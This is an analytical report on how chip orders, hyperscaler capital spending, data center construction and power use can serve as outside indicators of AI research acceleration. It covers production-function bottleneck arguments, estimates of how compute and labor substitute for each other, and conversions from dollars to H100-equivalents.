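# Compute purchases, capital spending and power use as outside indicators of AI progress

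## What the indicators measure and what an observer wants to know

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and run their models on specialised chips, in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a small city. The research that improves the models happens inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers, forecasters and officials discussed how far AI systems might take over that research. The report concludes that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that the companies choose to release. The participants broadly agreed that a rapid, self-reinforcing speed-up was possible, but disagreed about how likely it was. The report warns that it could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company.

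Chips, buildings and electricity are harder to hide. Suppliers book revenue, listed companies report what they spend, and construction sites appear in satellite images. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment, known as capital expenditure (capex). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the increase from a year earlier at 84%. Observers can track these indicators without anyone's permission, but they want to know the speed of research, and the indicators only let them estimate capacity.

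### From order to use

Compute means either the computing capacity of AI chips or the amount of calculation done on them. Because chips differ in capacity, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. The research institute Epoch AI converts chips to this unit using the theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations they can perform per second, which is 1,979 trillion for the H100. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, counts as about 2.5 units.

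A unit of compute starts as an order, often from a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. At this stage only the buyer and the supplier know which chips will arrive and when. Investors get a coarser view from purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for chips or cloud capacity in later years. Companies report these commitments before they spend the money. According to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the third-quarter results, Google's parent Alphabet had commitments of more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Investors cannot tell from a single total like this how many chips will arrive in a given month.

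The supplier then ships the chip and records a sale. Outsiders can use suppliers' accounts and other disclosures to estimate how many chips were shipped, as Epoch AI does in the sales database listed in *The finances of AI*. A sale does not always mean that a data center has the chip. Nvidia may book the revenue when it sells to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company receives the chip.

Chips can be installed only in a finished building with power and cooling, and the company that operates the data center controls this stage. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between a machine's delivery and its first income; by late 2025 it described the wait as weeks. Even short delays can leave a large gap between chips sold and chips running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly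 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter and 12 million if it was two. The public can track the buildings through satellite images and construction permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites this way, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

A utility learns of a large data center early, because the developer has to request a connection, and it can meter the load once the machines are running. Part of that load goes to cooling and losses, and the part that reaches the computers is called IT power. Some operators build behind-the-meter generation, a power plant at the data center that supplies it without using the public grid. The utility's meter then does not record some or all of the consumption.

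The last stage is use, where the names on the contracts no longer reliably show who is using the chips. Cloud companies own nearly all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. An observer may therefore trace chips, a building and a power line to one company when a competitor is using the chips. Even the owner, which knows who rents the chips, knows less than the tenant about what they are used for.

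Two delays run through the whole chain. Lead time is the time between ordering capacity and being able to use it, and it grows with the size of the order. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough values:

| What the developer needs | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Rental of up to a few thousand chips | close to zero |
| Purchase of tens of thousands of chips | about half a year |
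| A new data center | one to two years |
| A very large data center or its power plant | two to three years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | four to five years |

These are typical values, and a builder in a hurry can finish sooner, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days. The other delay is reporting lag, the time between an event and the publication of data that show it. For example, spending in July 2026 became public only with the quarterly results in October.

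A problem anywhere in the chain can change the published figures. Microsoft's capex for the third quarter of 2026 was below its forecast. The company said outside suppliers had delivered some cloud capacity late and its overall plan had not changed. An observer who took the shortfall as a sign that Microsoft wanted to spend less, or even that research was slowing, would have misread a delivery delay.

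### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute mainly for training, experiments and inference. In training, chips run text or other data through a model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the model's billions of numbers to reduce the error. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs that test whether an idea works before the developer commits a large budget to it. Inference means running a trained model, either for customers or for the developer's own staff and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves).

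The cost of a new model includes much more than the final training run that produces it. Developers first run many trials, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs took less than a quarter of research compute spending at the three companies it examined. Research compute includes all training and experiments, as well as the agents that work on the developer's own research.

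The same chips can do all of this because the activities all rely on the same arithmetic, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The activities also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer strengthens whatever led to success, so a large part of this training is inference. A chip also performs the same kind of operation whether a customer asks for a piece of software or an agent inside the company writes code for the next model. Observers can't distinguish these uses from the road or in satellite images, because only the origin of the request differs.

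A developer can reassign chips by changing a schedule, with no new order, building or power line, but there are limits. Cloud companies run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the developer may lack the operational control to move those chips to research. Experiments also tend to use hardware less efficiently than final training runs, since jobs fail and machines wait while researchers debug, so a chip moved from final training to experiments tends to do less useful calculation.

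### Research acceleration

Research acceleration means that AI capabilities improve faster than their earlier trend because the research itself goes faster. The earlier trend already included very fast growth in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If a company keeps quadrupling its compute every year while its models improve at the old pace, its spending will set records but its research will not have accelerated. If the models begin to improve twice as fast with the same growth in compute, research may well have accelerated, but the purchase records will look the same.

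A developer that doubles its customers needs more chips to serve them, even if its researchers work no faster. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest comparing inference inside the company with inference for customers. AI systems may be taking over research work if internal inference grows faster, but the company may simply be getting bigger if both grow at the same rate. They also propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to compute, though they concede that this share is ambiguous because larger training runs, more expensive chips or waste can all raise it.

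Automating research also does not guarantee that it speeds up. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do nearly every research task while one human activity, such as setting the direction of the work, held back the rest. An outsider who learned that agents used half of a developer's compute would know a good deal about how the company works, but not whether its research had sped up.

### Four explanations of a build-up

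A sharp rise in chip purchases and data center construction has at least four possible explanations, and in any given year more than one of them is probably true.

Customer demand for AI may be outgrowing supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal estimate that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year while supply was growing three- to fourfold, with the warning that the two are hard to compare. The hourly price of renting a chip also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. The price rise is decent evidence of scarcity but weaker evidence of who caused it, because developers that rent chips for research also push up the price.

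The build-up may instead reflect hardware-led acceleration, which depends on installing more or better chips. AI systems speed up research, the research needs more experiments, and the developer buys chips to run them. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes a broader loop that would begin if a chip that costs $2 an hour to run could do the work of an office worker. Chip production would then attract trillions of dollars, and the extra chips would train and run better AI. The income in that loop comes from selling the work of AI systems, so this explanation overlaps with customer demand even in principle.

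Software-led acceleration comes from better algorithms and AI research labor on existing chips. A developer moves compute from customers or large training runs to research agents and their experiments, or gets more out of the research compute it already has. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will devote 35% of its compute to research experiments, 20% to generating synthetic training data and only 5–10% to running the AI researchers. The forecast also assumes large hardware growth, but the reallocation alone would not require new chips.

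Finally, companies may be overbuilding on speculation. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon turned negative in the third quarter of 2026, and that investors marked down the big technology companies heavily. The investor David Cahn argues in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only a bet on artificial general intelligence can explain the debt-funded part of the building boom, though this is one investor's view. Negative cash flow shows that spending has exceeded income, but this would also happen to a company building sensibly for customers who arrive next year.

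The predictions below follow from the definitions of the four explanations and assume that other things are equal. "Rise" and "no change" are relative to the growth already under way.

| Explanation | Chip orders | Capex | Construction | Power | Share of compute used for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing customer demand | Rise | Rises | Rises | Rises as sites open | Flat or falling |
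| Hardware-led acceleration | Rise | Rises | Rises | Rises as sites open | Rising |
| Software-led acceleration | Possibly no change | Possibly no change | Possibly no change | Little or no change | Rising, or flat with more output per chip |
| Speculative overbuilding | Rise, then sharp cuts | Rises, then falls | Rises, then projects stall | Falls short of what the sites could draw | No clear prediction; idle chips may go to research |

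Customer demand and hardware-led acceleration have the same entries in the table for orders, capex, construction and power. They differ only in the share of compute used for research, so one reliable figure for that share would do more to distinguish them than many quarters of capex reports. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing some evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks customer demand is three times as likely as hardware-led acceleration, and that a record quarter of chip orders has a 90% chance under the first and a 95% chance under the second. Seeing a record quarter would move the odds only from 3 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1. Now suppose the observer learns instead that the research share of compute has jumped, which has a 10% chance under customer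 demand and a 60% chance under hardware-led acceleration. The odds would then move from 3 to 1 to 1 to 2.

That number is also the hardest to get. Chan and colleagues rate data on how a company divides its compute as highly sensitive, because a competitor could use the data to learn how much compute the company has and how productively it does research. They add that in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing even the compute used in their pre-training runs.

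An observer can distinguish overbuilding from the other explanations mainly by waiting. While the money lasts, a company that is overbuilding places orders that look like everyone else's. The overbuilding becomes visible later, when sites stand half finished or draw much less power than planned.

Software-led acceleration raises a different problem because it may not change compute purchases. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. If that rate held steady, it would be equally consistent with research having sped up on existing chips or not, so it should not change an observer's estimate of which had happened. Purchases might still respond later. Faster research could make each chip more valuable to its owner, and a developer that took chips away from paying customers would have a reason to replace them. But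 a new data center takes a year or more to build, and until then the developer would be limited to chips it already had, could rent, or had ordered before the speed-up began. How far research could accelerate in that interval is in dispute, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat it as a question of how easily research labor can substitute for compute.

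## Whether faster research would need more hardware

Purchases can reveal research acceleration only if faster research needs more hardware. If every new idea needs an experiment and every experiment needs chips, a developer needs more chips to do research much faster, so flat purchases are decent evidence that research has not sped up greatly.

### Three feedback loops

AI systems could improve AI through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats each of these as a feedback loop in which better AI does work that leads to better AI. The table gives Forethought's rough odds that each loop would keep speeding up once AI had taken over all the work in it. A loop keeps speeding up if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. The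 odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The last column is this report's inference from what each loop involves.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Odds of speeding up by itself | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | About three months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | About 50% | Possibly nothing |
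| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chip makers and their equipment suppliers | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% | New chip generations, refitted factories |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | About 80% | New factories, mines and power plants |

The chip technology loop could raise computing capacity without raising the number of chips.

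Forethought expects AI to take over software work first, because the work is entirely virtual and developers can generate the training data for automating it themselves. Chip research relies more on specialised knowledge that experts pass on in person, and chip production needs advanced robots. The software feedback loop, which has the shortest delay and leaves the fewest outside traces, would therefore probably start first, and the chip technology and chip production loops would add to it later. Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. A boom in chip factories could therefore be a late sign of acceleration that began in software.

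Most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that rapid software progress would quickly make such measures outdated for the leading developers, so regulators would also have to monitor the companies' research progress and the most powerful systems they use internally.

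### The bottleneck argument

The main objection to software-led acceleration is that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works. A million AI researchers might design excellent experiments, but they would have to share the same chips. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so each further advance would need more experiments.

Economists make this precise with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The inputs here are research labor, meaning the work of human researchers and of AI agents that do research, and research compute. In this formula research compute covers only the chips that run experiments, because the agents' work already counts as labor. The version with a constant elasticity of substitution is:

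F = [γ·K^r + (1 − γ)·L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is research labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labor by about σ percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough extra labor can make up for missing compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute caps research effort however much labor the developer adds.

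For example, suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, so research effort is also 1. Better algorithms then let a developer run more agents on the same chips, which raises labor tenfold while compute for experiments stays fixed. If the inputs are substitutes, with σ = 2, then r is 0.5 and effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.16)², or about 4.3. If they are complements, with σ = 0.5, then r is −1 and effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The table shows results for other values.

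| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 100 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | just under 2 | 2 |

Extra labor also makes each additional chip more valuable. In the example, after labor rises tenfold, one more unit of compute adds about 3.3 times as much effort as before if σ is 0.5, and about 2.1 times as much if σ is 2. The developer would therefore want more chips in both cases. But if labor and compute are substitutes (σ of 2), research would already have sped up a lot before the new chips arrived.

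A jump in research effort leads to lasting acceleration only if it outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. To work out when it would, Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ·F^λ, where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort, φ captures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ allows for losses when many researchers work in parallel. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, is below 1, fixed compute caps F, and progress explodes only if φ is above 1. They find this implausible, since a human team of constant size could then have set off the explosion by itself. If σ is above 1, φ and λ need only sum to more than 1, which they consider possible given the mixed evidence.

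### Evidence from four developers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four developers combined staff and compute as prices changed. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, which gives only 27 yearly observations. Staff numbers come from the commercial database PitchBook and training compute from Epoch AI. They took wages from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They used cloud rental rates for the price of compute. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

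Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. With the equal weights from the example above, a tenfold rise in labor would multiply research effort by about 4.6.

The other model replaces compute with the number of experiments a developer can run near the size of its largest models, on the reasoning that experiments must grow with the models they inform. Its estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments is −0.10. The theory rules out a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

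The two models disagree because they use different prices. The baseline model uses the price of computing, which fell a lot relative to researchers' wages over the decade. The frontier model uses the cost of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so fast. Meanwhile, developers shifted their spending from wages towards compute. In the baseline model, this means they bought more of something that had become cheaper, as one would expect if compute and researchers are substitutes. In the frontier model, they spent a growing share on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

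Neither result deserves much confidence. If the assumed one-third ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates would not be affected, but if the true ratio changed, both could be wrong. The assumption is a bigger problem for the frontier model, where it implies that each developer could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, far from the assumed one to three. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that developers give research teams randomly assigned amounts of labor and compute and compare the results, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress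 with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Without good data from AI research, sceptics have used elasticities from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7, which implies that AI research on fixed compute could reach at most roughly six times its current speed, even with unlimited labor. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reports that economists' estimates imply maximum speeds between 2 and 100 times today's pace, but gives several reasons to think that compute constrains AI research less than these estimates suggest.

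Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could raise labor by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms gradually reorganize production around whatever is plentiful. Automated researchers that think quickly might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

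Davidson also disputes that the important input is fixed, because more efficient algorithms let a developer run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that these do not come to need less compute. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade. Davidson argues that progress in algorithms should have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck.

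This is good evidence against perfect complements, but weaker evidence against milder complementarity, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time. Algorithmic progress may also have depended on the growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress raised efficiency by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Some new algorithms may help only in larger training runs. If so, better algorithms would soon stop helping a developer whose compute stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected compute to keep growing.

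Davidson's own best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. The exact value would hardly matter at first. As the table above shows, ten times the labor gives 2.8 times the effort at one end of his range and 3.2 times at the other. The ceiling becomes important only after labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. He chose this range largely because he judged, after conversations with AI researchers, that a lower maximum speed would be implausible.

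Historical estimates of the returns to research effort also have problems. According to Forethought, Epoch AI's estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of research input, depending on the field. Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of researchers in a field. This leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which came from image recognition. It also does not separate the effect of labor from that of compute, which was growing at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labor had a weight of a third and σ were 1, doubling labor alone would achieve only a third as much as doubling both inputs. Epoch AI's range would then fall to about 0.3 to 1.2, mostly below the level at which progress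 speeds up.

More chips might not remove the limits on how much research can be done in parallel. Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that most models place no limit on how many researchers can work side by side. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million agents are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work. The ability to divide up research is itself a technology, and Anthropic's teams of coordinated agents are an early example. The usual forecasts hold if this technology improves as fast as research effort grows, but if it improves too slowly, automation could speed up research once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast it improves, so we can't tell from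 past growth in software efficiency whether an acceleration would last.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought measures a software-led acceleration by the growth in effective training compute, which is the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Forethought estimates that it has recently doubled about every three months. At that rate, the same growth would take about four years and involve large purchases of chips.

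Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that software could improve about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. It equates this with about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The theoretical maximum speed would be about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling every day or so. But in one scenario Forethought finds fairly plausible, the fast software-led acceleration slows after a thousandfold gain, and growth after that is slower and depends on chips.

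An acceleration that took less than a year could be over before a data center ordered at its start had opened.

### GPT-5 and the size of training runs

OpenAI's models are a milder historical case, in which progress continued even though one measure of compute probably fell. Each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training if the pattern had continued. Instead, it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, a model from earlier in 2025 that many people found disappointing. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

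Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to new methods of post-training, which refines a model after its main training on large amounts of data (pre-training). From late 2024, developers could use these methods to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training. Applying the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

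Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably larger than for GPT-4.5. An observer who tracked only final training runs might have concluded that OpenAI was scaling back. GPT-5 shows that better methods can sharply reduce the compute in a final run, but it is not an example of research accelerating on fixed hardware.

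Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Data on later models provide only a partial test of this view. An undated Epoch AI summary lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Informal estimates for Anthropic's Mythos models of 2026 are around 10^27, which would mean that the growth had resumed. But Cunningham and colleagues call compute estimates for models since 2024 uncertain.

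### Whether the feedback can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to research that progress would keep accelerating even if human staff and compute stayed fixed. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. The response of AI capabilities to more efficient algorithms is about 6.5, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The paper has almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, the response of research effort to better AI, so it calculates how large that response would have to be. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each additional point on the index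 would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey that Anthropic published in 2026, its staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required a gain of more than nine times. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The research organisation METR surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2–4% per point.

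The threshold is less certain than the productivity gap makes it look. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point on the index to add more to research productivity as AI improves, so an average over the past two years could understate the current value.

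Their calculation holds compute fixed, but in practice better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback could sustain an acceleration even where the software loop is too weak to do so alone. The extra chips would appear in purchases. They also think AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at the work customers pay for, and consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all capabilities. The developer would then gain little extra revenue to spend on hardware, although investors might still provide the money if they learned what was happening.

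## Converting capital spending and chip orders into computing capacity

Companies report their purchases in dollars, but an observer of AI research needs them in units of compute. To convert dollars to compute, the observer has to estimate how much of the money went to AI servers, what those servers cost, and how much computation their chips can do. The errors in these estimates add up, so compute estimates based on the same quarter of spending can differ by a factor of two.

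### Spending in the third quarter of 2026

The four largest hyperscalers published their results for July to September at the end of October. Most of the figures below come from Fitzgerald, but Microsoft's spending for the quarter comes from Finance.ua and its growth rate from the Israeli news site ynet.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Change from a year earlier | Plan for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
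| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range for the combined plans. The plans totaled about $640 billion in January, so the companies' forecasts at that point were at least $80 billion too low.

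Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither gave a number. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless developers agree to slow down. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion, which would leave the hyperscalers with a negative cash flow of about $163 billion. The four-company total also leaves out SpaceX. According to Finance.ua, SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, more than Amazon plans to spend this year.

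Even the historical figures depend on how capital spending is defined. Finance.ua puts Amazon's quarter at $75.8 billion, about $3 billion below Fitzgerald's figure, because Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion for the four companies over the first nine months of the year. The Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* counts $496.7 billion because it includes only purchases of property and equipment. The gap of under 4% is small beside growth of 80% or 90%, but an observer who switched definitions between quarters could mistake it for a change in the pace of spending.

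### Separating AI servers from everything else

Amazon's total includes the warehouses and delivery network of its retail business. Its cloud business, AWS, spent $51.1 billion, or 65% of the total. (Fitzgerald's text gives 73%, which doesn't match his dollar figures.) AWS also sells storage and ordinary computing, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of these services. AWS may therefore buy an ordinary server because of AI demand even if the server does no AI work, and no published breakdown of spending would settle how to count it.

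About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% on data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. Technical infrastructure made up the vast majority of its capex, so servers and networking cost at most $33.4 billion. That figure includes the machines that run search and YouTube as well as AI servers, and Epoch AI notes that Google does not consistently report AI capex separately. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* describes an earlier split of 60% for servers and 40% for data centers and networking, which is not directly comparable because it groups networking with data centers.

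An observer can still estimate an upper limit on compute. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units or TPUs, and The Next Web puts the price of 400,000 Ironwood-generation chips, delivered in finished racks, at an estimated $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Ironwood performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), so each chip equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents. If Alphabet had spent all $33.4 billion on Ironwood racks, it would have bought 1.3 million chips, or about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. The true figure must be lower, because the money also paid for ordinary servers and Nvidia chips. Dividing by Epoch AI's estimate of about $12,000 for the bare chip would wrongly double the number of chips, because it leaves out the racks they need to run.

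A rougher check on all four companies uses Epoch AI's estimate that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front. At that price, their third-quarter capex, excluding Amazon's spending outside AWS, would pay for at most 4.8 gigawatts of AI data centers.

### Correcting for price

Spending also rises when prices do. If spending rises 77% in a year and prices rise 20%, real purchases rise by 1.77/1.20 − 1, or about 47%. With the same price increase, the third quarter's 84% rise in spending would be a real increase of 53%.

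The 20% is an assumption, and memory costs are a good way to test it. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, accounted for 63% of the chips' component costs by spring 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. The other components' share therefore fell from 48% to 37%. If their prices had stayed the same and the whole shift came from more expensive memory, total component costs would have risen by 48/37 − 1, or 30%, in roughly two years, which is about 14% a year.

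But part of the shift came from chips carrying more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, while the otherwise similar H100 has 80, so 14% is probably too high for the average rate of price increase. It could still be too low for 2026 if memory prices rose mostly in the last few months of the period, and it excludes the ordinary memory in a server.

Suppliers can raise prices by less or more than their costs rise. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its chip sales estimates, puts the production cost of the H200's extra memory at about $1,000 per chip. At a gross margin of 75%, meaning that production costs are 25% of the price, this implies a price increase of about $4,000.

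Under Epoch AI's price assumptions for 2025, the newer GB200 cost almost 50% more per chip than an H100 or H200, but roughly 40% less for the same number of 8-bit operations. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 or H200 cost between $22,000 and $30,000, and a GB200 between $33,000 and $42,000. Since a GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, it cost $13,000 to $17,000 per H100-equivalent.

The totals also suggest that capital spending per unit of compute is falling. If the four companies' purchases of compute had kept pace with Epoch AI's worldwide rate of about 2.5-fold a year while their capex rose 84%, each unit of compute would have taken about 26% less capital spending than a year earlier. This comparison is rough because other companies also buy chips and chips may now take a larger share of capex. The table shows how much the choice of price matters.

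| Assumed price change over the year | Basis | Real growth if spending rises 84% |
|---|---|---|
| +20% | Illustration | 53% |
| +14% | The whole rise in memory's share is price, and all capex follows it | 61% |
| 0% | No correction | 84% |
| −26% | Price per unit of compute, from worldwide chip sales | about 150% |

The last row is circular as a forecast because it starts from the growth in compute, but it shows that an observer who corrected only for component inflation could badly underestimate how much computing capacity the companies had bought. Rental prices for existing chips rose in early 2026, so new chips can make computation cheaper even during a shortage.

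### From a supplier's revenue to a number of chips

Starting from chip companies' sales avoids most of the trouble with ordinary servers and buildings. Epoch AI uses this approach to estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold. Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and separates computing products from networking. Epoch AI takes the computing revenue, removes 1–5% for software and cloud services, and divides the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's managers tell investors. It then divides the revenue from each model by an estimated price.

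In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia had $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200. At $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that is 260,000 to 330,000 chips. The price is the least reliable part of this calculation because Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others in complete servers, and large customers negotiate discounts. Analysts' estimates for the H100 alone have ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000.

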